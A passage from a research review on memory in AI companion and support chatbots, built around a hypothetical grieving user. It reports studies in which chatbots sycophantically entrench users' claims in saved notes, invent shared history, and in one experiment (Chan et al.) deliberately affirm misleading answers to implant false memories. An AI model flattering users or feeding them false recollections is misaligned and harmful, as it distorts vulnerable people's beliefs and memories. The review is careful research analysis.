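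Memory profiles increased this kind of sycophancy by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% in Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference in GPT-5.1. The problem can therefore occur with real people's histories. Most of the students' messages were probably routine, and the study did not select people in distress.

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol, in two personal assistant programs that write their own notes. A simulated user made a questionable claim in one chat. The assistant then answered neutral questions in a second chat, where its notes were all it could see of the first. One user insisted that discarding belongings is never right and promoted a method called "Sentimental Archiving". When the user later asked for a guide to help clients tackle clutter, the assistant told the clients to catalogue every item.

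Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the assistant had saved it, compared with 35.6% where it had not. In the newest models from four developers, the rates were lower, at 40.8% and 16.8%, but the rate was still more than twice as high when the claim had been saved. The assistants chose what to save, so the saved claims might have been more persuasive to begin with, but that cannot fully explain the difference, because the gap was still 28 percentage points when comparing runs of the same task.

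The assistants also tended to strengthen a claim when they wrote it down. In 38.8% of runs, they gave the claim more authority than the user had, for instance by recording an opinion as a settled fact. In 25%, they left out the source. In Hannah's case, "Hannah feels that everyone leaves her" could become "People leave Hannah".

Mao and colleagues found that retracting the claim later helped much less than it did in MIST. They tested MiniMax-M3 with follow-up questions on the same subject as the claim. In one of the two programs, 36.3% of answers relied on the claim when the user didn't correct it, 33.6% after the user took it back in conversation and 30.3% after the user asked the assistant to edit the note. MIST's users admitted their mistakes before the software had written its notes, which may explain the difference.

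### User profiles and emotional judgement

A memory can change an answer even if it doesn't contain a belief. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) at Amazon studied how a user's background affects how well models understand emotions. They used a psychological test of short scenarios. In one, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the model has to choose what he most likely feels. The correct answer is joy, whoever the user is. The researchers removed nine of the 42 scenarios because the answer might reasonably depend on someone's background.

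They then gave 15 models profiles of 30 invented users. Each had an advantaged version, with money and good connections, and a disadvantaged one. Adding a profile of either kind made most of the models less accurate, as these examples show:

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
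| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6% | 69.9% | 69.5% |

The paper emphasises the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users, but for Claude and Llama, having any profile mattered more than which group the user belonged to. There were 33 scenarios, so each accounts for about three percentage points, and Claude's gap between the two groups is about one scenario. GPT-OSS improved with a profile. All of these models are now old.

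Kevin is not the user, so the scenarios are an odd match for a support conversation. A second test was closer, with questions such as "I'm feeling anxious about my upcoming presentation. What should I do?" Claude 3.7 was worse at choosing the response experts preferred when the profile described a woman or a non-binary person than when it described a man. A version of Qwen3 4B did better for women and non-binary people than for men. The bias therefore depends on the model, so a developer would have to test each one for it.

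Many questions that people ask a support chatbot have no correct answer. For these, much the same team developed a method called DriftLens, which compares a model's written reasoning with and without a fact about the user (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *DRIFTLENS*). They chose 422 questions for which personal characteristics should not matter. Another model labelled each step of the reasoning by the kind of value it appealed to, such as preventing harm, getting something done or emotional experience. One of the two measures of drift is:

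Drift = mismatched steps in the best alignment ÷ number of steps in the longer sequence

If two answers each have four steps and only their last steps appeal to different kinds of value, the drift is 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25.

Facts such as the user's age, occupation or disability changed the reasoning of all four models tested, by 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations. Meaningless filler added to a question made no significant difference. In a workplace dispute, for example, a model might focus on emotional validation instead of legal risks because its notes describe the user as young. The final answers often remained plausible, so a user would have no obvious sign that the reasoning had changed.

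Major life events, including bereavement, had a stronger effect, raising drift in Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 78% over its normal variation between answers. The researchers included these events to check that the method could detect a large change, and did not treat the change as an error. A chatbot probably should reason differently when it knows that Hannah's sister has died. The researchers describe the drift caused by personal characteristics as a warning sign that needs follow-up, not direct evidence of harm. Additional training reduced this drift in three small models, but no method worked best in all of them.

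### What this could mean for someone who believes "everyone leaves me"

Applying these results to Hannah is an inference, because none of the tests used distressed people. Nor did any examine the reinforced delusions that some lawsuits allege. But a support chatbot should handle a belief like hers carefully. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), a trial of a chatbot for people after a breakup, cites research linking negative beliefs about oneself and one's relationships to grief and depression. It warns that rigid or catastrophic interpretations may need to be challenged rather than affirmed.

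Her question about Priya resembles MIST's moral dilemmas more than its science questions, because the model has no fact it can use to challenge her belief. Without the stored remark, the chatbot might suggest that Priya is busy or missed the message, but the remark may make it more likely to assume that Priya is abandoning her and write, "It makes sense that this hurts, when people keep leaving you."

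In MIST, the most effective correction was for the user to admit the mistake. Hannah is unlikely to tell the chatbot that she was wrong about everyone leaving her. More probably, Priya rings back and Hannah never mentions it, so the belief stays in the chatbot's notes without the call that contradicts it.

Deleting the remark would also leave the chatbot without a record of her fear, which helps explain why two days of silence upset her so much. It might be better to store the remark as something she felt on a particular day, along with the fact that her mother rings every evening. Even then, retrieving the old remark might lead to worse answers. When Xiang and colleagues tested changed preferences, Mem0 led to correct answers 53% of the time if it retrieved only the new preference, but 26% if it retrieved the old one as well.

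*MACBT* (2026) describes a more clinical system, designed to support cognitive behavioural therapy. When it detects a distorted belief, it records the type of distortion, the remark that revealed it, a severity score and how well earlier attempts to reframe the belief worked. It would store Hannah's remark "everyone leaves me" as a distorted belief to work on, not as a fact about her. But that label could be wrong, and if several people really have left her, the chatbot may dismiss what happened.

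In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to Hannah's situation. They built simulated users from the donated chat histories of 22 people and had them talk to an assistant with a memory system for 60 sessions. Halfway through, most of the simulated users had a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. The researchers did not test a version of the assistant without memory, so the study cannot show whether memory made its support better or worse.

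In sessions after a crisis, the assistant wrote something that clinicians considered unproductive only 1.8% of the time on average. But when users returned to the crisis and were making no progress, 18.4% of its advice came too early for them, compared with 10.1% when they were recovering. When users did not bring up the crisis again, 59% to 83% of sessions lacked support that clinicians expected, depending on the type of crisis. Most often, the assistant did not follow up or help plan the next steps. A chatbot could therefore remember Hannah's fear without ever endorsing it, but still not ask whether Priya had replied.

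## Experiments on how people respond to forgetting, false recall and correction

No experiment appears to have measured people's distress after a companion chatbot invented shared history, such as a funeral conversation that never happened. Researchers need real participants to learn how this feels, or how it feels when a chatbot forgets a death, because simulated users cannot tell them. The available studies cover related questions, such as how people react when a chatbot forgets, and whether it can mislead them about something they saw.

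### Being forgotten

*Memory Limitations and Relationship Maintenance in Human-AI Chatbot Interactions* (Danisan, 2026), a student thesis from Leiden University, comes closest to examining the experience of being forgotten in a personal conversation. Danisan interviewed 12 frequent users, eight of ChatGPT and four of Character.AI, for 45 to 60 minutes each and coded the transcripts for common themes. Danisan did not vary what the chatbots remembered or measure distress on a scale, so the thesis cannot show what forgetting causes.

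Eleven participants described a chatbot forgetting something, but this is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because Danisan had advertised for people with at least one memorable experience of it. Ten spoke of annoyance or frustration, and six reacted more strongly when the lost information was personal, using words such as "hurt" and "disappointed". One compared it to a sister forgetting their birthday. Another had turned to a Character.AI companion out of loneliness after leaving a large family, and had talked to it for at least 30 hours before it lost track of who they were. At the other extreme, a ChatGPT user felt something for "maybe a millisecond".

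After the chatbot forgot something, three participants said they became less open or gave fewer details, while two said they stayed as open as before or became more so. Most participants tried to repair the conversation by correcting the chatbot, changing the subject or starting again with a summary. One would "gaslight the bot until it believes that what I'm saying is true". This can restore a forgotten fact, but it would work just as well to make the chatbot accept something the user had misremembered.

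Danisan counted contradictions as well as omissions as forgetting. One participant had told ChatGPT that they were introverted, but it later advised them as if they liked to go out a lot. Danisan relied on what participants recalled and did not try to establish the technical cause, so the interviews cannot separate the effect of a lost fact from the effect of a false one.

### False recall compared with forgetting

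An older, peer-reviewed experiment, *ForgetMeNot* (Richards and Bransky, 2014), did separate them. Participants talked online to a virtual estate agent in three sessions. The agent recalled all or part of what a participant had told it, recalled it wrongly, or did not recall it at all. This information was about either the property search or the participant's own life.

Participants enjoyed the conversations more when the agent remembered them. When it recalled something wrongly, they were highly frustrated and found its memory unnatural. Forgetting seemed more natural, whether the agent admitted it or never mentioned the subject, and could make the agent more believable. Bransky and Richards (2011) noted in their first report on the experiment, *Users's expectations of IVA recall and forgetting*, that even a total loss of recall was less frustrating than an incorrect memory.

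This is the best experimental evidence that a chatbot should abstain when it has no record. If Hannah asks what she said about Ruth's funeral, "I have no record of that" would probably frustrate her less than an invented reading. But an estate agent is very different from a support chatbot, and some participants did not want to answer its personal questions. The researchers found no significant difference between personal and practical information, though they thought a larger sample might show one. They also tested wrong versions of things people had disclosed, which is closer to getting the date of Ruth's death wrong than to inventing a conversation about her funeral.

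The experiment also predates today's chatbots, whose users may expect more of them. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of memory in AI companions, one participant had to correct a romantic backstory that the AI had invented for a fictional character: "That episode does not exist." Chatbots therefore still make such errors, but this one was about a fictional character, and an interview cannot establish whether the same error about a real relationship would hurt more.

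### Whether people want to be remembered

People sometimes find it easier to confide in a stranger on a train because they will never meet again, though companies tend to present memory as something every user wants. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) tested whether a chatbot could make confiding easier in the same way.

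In one experiment, 127 American adults each talked to a chatbot twice, about a day apart. For 63 of them, the chatbot introduced itself as a friendly stranger who would not remember the conversation and could therefore stay free of judgement. For the other 64, it introduced itself as a friendly companion that would remember and get to know them. In the second session, the companion version also displayed the first conversation above the new one.

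Both versions asked the same questions. One session covered hobbies and tastes, the other loneliness, lost relationships and the difficulty of making friends. The researchers randomised the order, then asked participants to rate the experience from 1 to 7. These are the results for the emotional conversation:

| Rating | When it took place | Stranger | Companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in disclosing | First session | 5.92 | 5.20 |
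| Comfort in disclosing | Second session, after hobbies | 6.04 | 5.87 |
| Enjoyment | Second session, after hobbies | 4.77 | 5.70 |
| Wish to continue | Second session, after hobbies | 4.27 | 5.24 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in the second row. People who had to discuss loneliness straight away were more comfortable with the stranger. Once they had chatted about books and food, that advantage disappeared, and they enjoyed the companion more. One participant said that starting with "safe/easy" topics had made them more willing to open up.

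In the first session, neither chatbot had anything to remember, so the difference in comfort must come from how they described themselves. These descriptions differed in more than memory, since the companion also offered closeness and the stranger offered freedom from judgement, and the experiment does not show which of these mattered. The companion also never forgot or misremembered anything.

The results are also less clear than the table suggests. When the researchers combined both sessions and both topics, the two versions did not differ significantly in comfort, enjoyment or the wish to continue. Participants rated themselves equally honest with both. There were only about 32 people in each combination of version and topic order, and a typical conversation lasted three or four minutes. The study is good evidence against assuming that everyone wants to be remembered from the first message,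 but it cannot show what people want after months of confiding in the same chatbot.

The stranger's promise to forget was not strictly true either, because the researchers recorded what participants wrote to both versions, although they did not read it. People can therefore feel safer because a chatbot says it will forget, even when someone is keeping the text.

Whether people want a chatbot to remember something, and for how long, may also depend on what it is. A participant in *Before Bringing It Up* preferred the AI not to remember a passing mood, adding that "if it has to be remembered, one week is enough". Hannah might likewise want the chatbot to remember Ruth's death for years but forget within days that she wrote "everyone leaves me".

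### When a chatbot admits a mistake

A chatbot that gets something wrong can correct itself, or leave the correction to a help page or another program. Sen and Lee (2026) compared these options in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*. They recruited 120 people to talk for about 15 minutes with Drew, a sociable chatbot that asked about their day and favourite dishes and claimed to like Italian food.

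After this small talk, Drew falsely told participants either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who have trouble falling asleep should stay in bed. Participants rated how much they believed the claim, and the small talk resumed. Then a web page, Drew itself or an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the error.

Participants rated their belief again and also judged Drew. All the scales ran from 1 to 7:

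| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

The three corrections changed people's beliefs by similar amounts, and the differences in the last column could be due to chance. But people trusted Drew more when it had corrected itself, and several took the self-correction as a sign of honesty. In the other groups, some participants became suspicious of Drew's earlier friendliness, and one decided that it had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie to me!"

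Drew's correction also changed people's beliefs more if they felt they had disclosed more to Drew. The correlation was 0.38, compared with almost zero in the other two groups. This suggests that a user who has confided in a chatbot may take its correction more seriously than a correction from elsewhere. But the groups were small and, judging by the statistics, the analysis included only 102 of the 120 people.

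Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction repaired the error without damaging Drew's credibility. Their design does not quite support this, because it had no group in which the error went uncorrected and did not measure trust before the mistake. Participants may have trusted Drew less than if it had made no error. It is safer to conclude that they trusted Drew more after self-correction than after either of the two alternatives.

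This favours admitting a memory error directly in the conversation. If the chatbot has told Hannah that Ruth died in January, it could write, "I got that wrong. You told me she died on 2 February." But the researchers had decided in advance which claim was false and what the correction would be. A deployed chatbot has to notice the error first, usually because the user points it out. If it wrongly "corrected" Hannah about her own sister, it would make matters worse.

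Admitting a mistake can also lead people to trust the software more than they should. One participant concluded from Drew's correction that "he learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", although the experiment did not later test whether Drew had learned anything. Hannah's chatbot could apologise convincingly and still leave January in its notes. In the tests by Mao and colleagues, later answers often relied on a false claim even after the user had asked the assistant to edit its note.

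Sen and Lee did not test repeated mistakes, which are likely if the stored note stays wrong. A participant in Danisan's thesis was audibly annoyed when describing how ChatGPT had to be reminded of an earlier instruction and then replied, "Oh yes, ha ha, silly me. I forgot." Such an apology may lose its value if the chatbot repeats the mistake.

### When the user and the machine disagree

To correct a chatbot, users have to trust their own memory over its account. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) studied this choice by showing 176 people a video in which a home healthcare robot tells a user that it is four o'clock and time for their medication. The user remembers the time as five o'clock. Participants imagined themselves in the user's place and chose what to do.

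Of the 166 participants who chose one of the two times, 68% chose the robot's. When participants named the most likely reason for the disagreement, they most often blamed the user, for instance for misremembering the time or for changing the schedule and forgetting.

The robot's explanation affected whom participants blamed. When it just repeated the time, half of them blamed the user. When it gave details from its records, including a change made on an iPad through a shared family account, 22% blamed the user and 35% suspected that someone else had changed the schedule. Participants given these details were still not significantly less likely to follow the robot. Showing people where a stored fact came from may help them work out what went wrong without making them confident enough to overrule it.

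Participants were judging a fictional person's memory, which is easier to doubt than one's own. People also expect a machine to get things like medication schedules right. Hannah would probably not accept that she had forgotten the month her sister died, but she might believe a chatbot's account of what she had written to it ten weeks earlier.

In *AI Never Forgets*, Liao and Cho (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users and found they thought that, compared with human memory, ChatGPT's was detailed and accurate and did not forget. This view gives users a reason to blame themselves when their memory and the chatbot's disagree.

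People are also poor at remembering whether they or an AI contributed something. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) studied ideas that people had produced with and without AI. Participants remembered the source of an estimated 39% of the ideas they recognised and had to guess the rest. They remembered the source of roughly 62% of the elaborations of those ideas, but tended to credit the AI when they could not remember. They also claimed to recognise 29% of ideas that were new.

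If the chatbot tells Hannah in May, "You said you wanted to write to her", she may recognise the suggestion without remembering that the chatbot made it. Developing an idea for a task is different from talking about grief, so the percentages may not apply here. Still, the study shows why familiarity is a poor guide to who said something.

### How a chatbot can change what people remember

A false claim could go unnoticed, and it might also alter the user's own memory. People reconstruct an event each time they recall it, and can absorb details they learned afterwards. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. Even the wording of a question can cause it. In a study by Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, people who had watched a film of a car accident gave different estimates of the cars' speed depending on the verb in the question.

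Loftus is also one of the researchers behind the main experiment with chatbots. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery lasting two and a half minutes. They randomly assigned the participants to four conditions:

- The control group went straight to the memory test.
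- A second group first completed a written survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading.
- A third group answered the same questions from a chatbot with a fixed script.
- The last group answered them from a chatbot that used a language model to respond to each answer. The researchers had instructed it to agree with the participant and reinforce what they said.

One misleading question was about a security camera at the place where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. If a participant said yes, the language-model chatbot confirmed the answer, added that the camera had probably captured the vehicle, and praised the participant's attention to detail.

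All the participants then took a memory test, and answered the same questions again a week later. The table shows how many of the five false details they accepted on average, as a percentage:

| Condition | Immediately | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

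The 36.4% figure corresponds to an average of 1.82 false details out of five, though Chan and colleagues sometimes describe it as the share of users who were misled. At first, the language-model chatbot led to significantly more errors than any other condition. The scripted chatbot was not significantly worse than the survey, which suggests that the language-model chatbot's agreement and added detail contributed more to the errors than the chat format did.

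The false memories lasted. Immediately after talking to the language-model chatbot, people accepted more than three times as many false details as the control group. A week later the ratio had fallen to 1.8, because the control group made more mistakes with time. The people who had talked to the chatbot were still more confident in their false memories than the control group.

A support chatbot could mislead Hannah in much the same way. It might ask, "When you read Ruth's letter at the funeral, was your mother with you?", which presupposes that Hannah read the letter. If she answers "I think so", a sycophantic chatbot may respond warmly and add details that she could later mistake for her own memories.

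### Later experiments and warnings

In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot that mixed false statements into an ordinary discussion. Their 180 participants read an article about Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. They then read an honest or misleading summary, discussed the article with an honest or misleading chatbot, or did neither.

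In *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026), people who had talked to the misleading chatbot recalled the most false points and the fewest true ones. The misleading summary had a smaller effect, which the paper describes as too small to rule out chance. Each group had only 36 people, and the researchers tested them immediately, on material with no personal relevance.

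The MIT Media Lab also tested images, in an experiment with 200 people. According to its overview, AI-generated videos made from AI-edited images led to roughly twice as many false recollections as unedited images. This could matter for companion apps that make pictures of the user and the companion together, though the experiment did not involve a companion.

The overview's claim that AI has an "unprecedented capacity" to distort memory is stronger than the evidence supports. *Unavoidable Social Contagion of False Memory From Robots to Humans* (2023) reports two experiments with 120 people in which a social robot sometimes gave participants wrong information before a test of which words they recognised. The robot influenced them about as much as another person did, and 77% of the words it had misreported became false memories.

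In the robot experiments, telling participants once that the robot might be wrong did not reduce their false memories. Frequent warnings about particular words made people more cautious overall but did not stop those words from becoming false memories. A permanent notice that a chatbot can make mistakes may therefore do little to protect users' memories, although the experiments used lists of neutral words, which are very different from a personal conversation.

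Talking to a chatbot about an event does not by itself damage memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) had a chatbot take an early account from people acting as witnesses, who then remembered more accurately or fully in a later interview. A support chatbot that asked Hannah open questions about the funeral might help her remember it, provided it did not supply the answers.

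### From a robbery video to a sister's funeral

None of these experiments shows that a support chatbot can change a user's memory of her own life. Chan and colleagues' participants watched a silent video of strangers once and had no stake in what happened. Hannah was at her sister's funeral, has probably thought about it often, and can ask her mother about it. The false details about the video were also minor, whereas Hannah would expect to remember reading a letter aloud at a funeral. The police chatbot misled people because the researchers designed it to, while a support chatbot's errors are usually accidental and may never be repeated.

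A user who trusts a support chatbot, talks to it daily for months and tells nobody else could also be more suggestible. Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people came to believe in entire childhood events that had never happened. In the original "Lost in the Mall" experiment, 25% of participants reported a false memory of getting lost in a shopping centre as a child, and 35% did so in a recent replication.

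In a combined analysis of eight memory-implantation studies with 423 participants, an average of 30.4% formed a false memory. The figure rose to 46.1% when researchers included details from the participant's own life in the suggestion, asked the participant to imagine the event, and showed no photograph of it. A companion chatbot that stores personal details and invites role-play could meet all these conditions. But the studies did not use chatbots, and the researchers were deliberately trying to implant a particular memory.

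A user's memory of what she told the chatbot is probably easier to change than her memory of the event. Hannah could remember Ruth's funeral perfectly and still come to believe that she had described it to the chatbot in March. She would have little reason to rehearse an old chat, and no relative could tell her what was in it. The mistake might do no harm by itself, but it would make the chatbot's false claim look accurate and give her a reason to believe the next invented memory.

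## What users of deployed apps report

Most of the evidence about memory in deployed companion apps comes from users' online posts, many of them on Replika's unofficial Reddit forum. Some of these users had confided in one chatbot for months or years, far longer than the participants in the experiments above. But they chose what to post, and readers can seldom check a post against the conversations it describes.

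### Forgotten deaths and forgotten marriages

Vidler and Middleweek (2026), in *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, studied the Replika forum from March 2017 to the start of 2021. Out of about 158,000 posts and comments, they selected the 14,081 that contained at least one of 321 search terms, and sorted them into overlapping groups:

| Group | Records | Examples of search terms |
|---|---|---|
| Functional errors | 3,126 | "crash", "won't load" |
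| Language errors | 2,868 | "scripted", "gibberish" |
| Errors of context, including forgetting | 1,800 | "forgot", "like a stranger" |
| Lost progress | 866 | "reset", "memories gone" |
| Language of intimacy | 7,032 | "my wife", "in love with" |

The word "forgot" came up 417 times in the posts Vidler and Middleweek studied. Users described companions that forgot a partner's name, or kept asking about dead relatives after users had told them about the death. These omissions reopened painful subjects that users had disclosed in confidence. Vidler and Middleweek quote none of the posts, to protect users' anonymity, and do not say how many people reported each kind of error.

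The 417 mentions are a poor measure of how often Replika forgot things. The software matched strings of letters regardless of meaning, so it would count "I forgot my password" as an error of context. It would also count praise for how well Replika understood the context, because "context" was a search term, one that came up 641 times. Vidler and Middleweek did not test how often their word list classified a post correctly.

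The list also finds omissions much better than false recall. It has more than twenty terms for forgetting but none that would pick up an invented memory, such as "that never happened" or "I never told it that". A post about a Replika making up a conversation would appear in the study only if it contained another term on the list.

The posts also predate the wide adoption of large language models in companion apps, and users complained about "scripted" replies more than three times as often as they wrote "forgot". An app that relies heavily on scripts forgets for different reasons than a modern chatbot does, and is probably less able to invent a detailed conversation.

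In *I tell him everything that I do*, Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues studied 111 more recent posts from the same forum, written in 2023 and 2024, and their 4,401 comments. By then Replika ran on a generative language model. One woman wrote that her companion sometimes forgot they were in a same-sex relationship and mistook her for a man, which hurt her. Another user thought their companion had forgotten that they were married, but found it rather sweet when it proposed again.

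It is unclear from either post what went wrong. The first companion may have lost the information that its user was a woman, or it may have guessed that someone with a girlfriend was a man, which would be over-inference. The posts show that users can react very differently to what looks like the same kind of mistake. Users also complained that Replika forgot or misstated personal information after software updates, and some called its altered behaviour "post update blues".

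Screenshots are better evidence than recollections because they preserve what the chatbot wrote. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, collected 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 users had posted on the forum up to March 2023. They judged that 10,371 of the excerpts and accompanying posts (29.3%) involved harmful behaviour by the chatbot, and divided this behaviour into six categories. These include misinformation and privacy violations, but none is specific to memory.

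A chatbot's false claim about its past conversations with a user would presumably count as misinformation, but it is hard to identify from a typical screenshot, which shows only a few exchanges. If a user posted a screenshot in which the chatbot wrote "You told me you read out one of her letters", a researcher could not tell whether the user had said so two months earlier. Checking would require the full log, and forum users rarely post months of conversation.

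Zhang and colleagues also classify the chatbot's role in each harm by how far it initiated the behaviour and how directly it took part. This distinction would be useful for memory errors, because developers would need different remedies for a chatbot that invents a funeral reading unprompted and for one that agrees when the user wrongly remembers having described one.

### Personal details that users hand over

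Many Replika users tell the app a great deal about themselves. The people in Henriksen and colleagues' study wrote about sharing their emotional struggles and sexual preferences. One told their companion every detail of the day, and the companion wrote it all down in its diary. Some users saw the app's memory and diary features as a way to bond, while another warned that a companion's requests for secrets could lead to a kind of dependency.

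Few users discussed privacy directly. The researchers applied labels for privacy 29 times, compared with 124 for mental health. Those who raised it worried about advertising, blackmail or a future change in the law, and some had begun to censor themselves. One user said Replika sometimes promised during sexual role-play not to disclose anything to Luka, the company that runs it. A chatbot operating on Luka's own service cannot guarantee that, just as Character.AI's therapist characters could not guarantee confidentiality.

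Chatbots may also draw out such details by talking about themselves. Cox and colleagues cite research in which a chatbot's self-disclosure encouraged users to reciprocate. Since a chatbot has no life to talk about, what it discloses may be invented, like the claim, described earlier, to have volunteered on a crisis line. A user could then reveal something painful in response to an invented story.

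### Why posts do not give an error rate

Zhang and colleagues' 29.3% is the share of the material they collected that was harmful, not the share of all Replika conversations. Users had posted that material because it was funny, moving, upsetting or otherwise worth showing to other people. Uneventful conversations, such as one in which Replika correctly remembered the name of a user's dog, are much less likely to appear.

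The forum had about 79,000 members in October 2024, while the app had attracted more than ten million users by 2023. Even if every member had used Replika, they would make up less than 1% of its users. The posts could also overstate or understate dissatisfaction. Angry users may post more often than contented ones, but someone whose companion forgot a death they had told it about might delete the app without telling anyone.

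A count of complaints cannot show whether an app is more faulty or its users just post more. If two apps each invent a memory for 100 users, and 50 of them complain on one app's lively forum while five complain on the other's quiet forum, the first app will look ten times worse.

Posts can show what kinds of harm occur, but not how often. A few credible accounts are enough to establish that a companion can ask how a dead relative is doing, and posts can reveal consequences that a researcher would not have thought to test. They seldom prove that the app caused a user's distress, because people who are already lonely, ill or grieving may be more likely to use a companion and to post about it.

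Donated conversations avoid part of this problem, because researchers can read the ordinary messages as well as the memorable ones. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, analysed 114 conversations that 110 adults donated from Replika and Character.AI. They looked for signs of emotional overreliance, such as deferring to the chatbot on important decisions, and separately for harm arising from the relationship.

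At least one sign of overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Evidence of harm appeared in 10.5% of conversations. Unlike the forum figure, these are rates within a known set of conversations, but they still apply only to volunteers. Only 167 of the 303 people in the original survey agreed to donate anything, and some of them supplied only screenshots.

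Nguyen and colleagues were not studying memory errors, and their data would be poorly suited to studying them. They excluded 41 transcripts that consisted of role-play, which is one of the most likely sources of false memories. Many of the remaining histories were short. Among the 63 participants whose files had usable dates, half had histories spanning about two and a half hours or less, which leaves little time for a chatbot to forget anything between conversations.

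### Shared history as a source of attachment

When memory works, it can help turn a series of chats into something that feels like a relationship. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied how this happens among teenagers. They used software to search 895,600 Reddit posts from 260 communities for mentions of attachment, distress or overuse. A language model then judged which posters were probably aged 13 to 17. The final set contained 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts.

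Namvarpour and colleagues attribute the appeal of these companions to three things: the chatbot responds to what the user has just written, seems to share a past with her, and gives the impression that somebody is there. Unlike a character in a novel, who may have a richer personality, a chatbot can ask the user how her exam went.

The main evidence that a shared past matters to users is the effort they put into preserving it. They maintained biographies for their characters, corrected forgotten details, saved prompts and copied out old conversations. One user kept reminding a character that kept forgetting. Namvarpour and colleagues call this emotional labour, because the user has to remember for both sides.

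This shows that some users value a shared past, but it is weaker evidence that the past made them attached, because someone who already loved a character for its voice or kindness would also want to save the conversations. The researchers present their account as a way of studying such relationships and do not claim to show what causes dependence. Kirk and colleagues' trial found that access to earlier chats had only a slight effect of this kind, but it studied the general public, whereas the Reddit study deliberately looked for people who wrote about attachment.

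The users' ages are uncertain too. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of those the model labelled as teenage were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts. Nobody verified any user's age, so the labels used to check the model were also judgements. Namvarpour and colleagues also paraphrased the users' words to make them harder to trace.

In one post relevant to false memory, a user described sometimes remembering an event but having trouble deciding whether it had happened in ordinary life or in a chat. Namvarpour and colleagues take this as a sign that conversations with a chatbot can enter a person's memories of their own life. One post is limited evidence for this, but it is consistent with the experiments in which people could not remember whether an idea had come from them or from an AI.

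For a user like Hannah, such confusion could compound an error in the chatbot's notes. The software might record her imagined phone call with Ruth as a real event, and months later she might be unsure whether they had made up before Ruth died. If the chatbot then mentioned the call as a fact, Hannah would share the mistake, so it would go uncorrected.

### What working memory does for disclosure and health advice

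In their review of earlier research, Namvarpour and colleagues report that a chatbot that remembers personal information can seem more familiar and encourage people to disclose more, while inaccurate or insensitive recall can undermine their trust. Min and colleagues cite studies in which people began to confide in language models only after spending time with them and coming to trust them. A memory error may therefore do more damage in the second month than on the first day, when the user has disclosed little and expects little.

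In 2024, Eunkyung Jo and colleagues published a study of how long-term memory affects what people disclose to public health chatbots that use language models. Disclosure matters in health care because a person who leaves out a symptom may get the wrong advice. A chatbot that checks in regularly could use its memory to ask whether last week's pain has eased.

Stored details can also improve a chatbot's advice. Min and colleagues cite Zaman and Hoque's study of ChatGPT users as evidence that a chatbot's memory can build up useful context for health advice, particularly for women in places with struggling health services and long waits. The persistent cough that ChatGPT recorded for one user would be useful context if that user could not see a doctor for weeks.

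### Lost memory, changed personality and removed features

Users often say that an update has killed, replaced or "lobotomised" their companion. They may be describing any of several events, and only some of these involve memory:

| What the user loses | What has happened | Example | Would a copy of the old chats help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | The app no longer has, or no longer uses, earlier conversations | A Character.AI user finds most older chats missing | Yes, if the app can read them |
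| Personality | The history remains but the chatbot writes differently | OpenAI replaces the model behind ChatGPT | Only partly |
| A feature | The chatbot refuses something it used to do | Replika stops erotic role-play | No |
| The whole service | The user loses access to everything | The companion app Soulmate closes | It could help to recreate the character elsewhere |

The Character.AI user whom Namvarpour and colleagues quote thought they had only hidden a conversation. Another user worried about the opposite problem, that ChatGPT might keep data even with its history turned off. Neither had enough control over their records to be sure that the app would keep or delete conversations as they wanted.

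The clearest report of a mass loss of memory comes from Vidler and Middleweek, who say that a December 2020 update to Replika wiped users' history with their companions. The number of posts in their data tripled in the following weeks, and they say that users wrote about the loss in terms resembling bereavement. They call the update a natural experiment that confirms how intimacy with a chatbot builds up over time.

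This goes further than their evidence allows. They had no comparison group, and people also complained after the update that they could not reconnect with their companion at all, so the distress may have had more than one cause. Their measurements also show little grief. The researchers scored the tone of posts from −1 to +1, and the average after the update fell to +0.102, which is still mildly positive and higher than the average for any of their four groups of errors. The evidence of grief therefore comes from their own reading of the posts.

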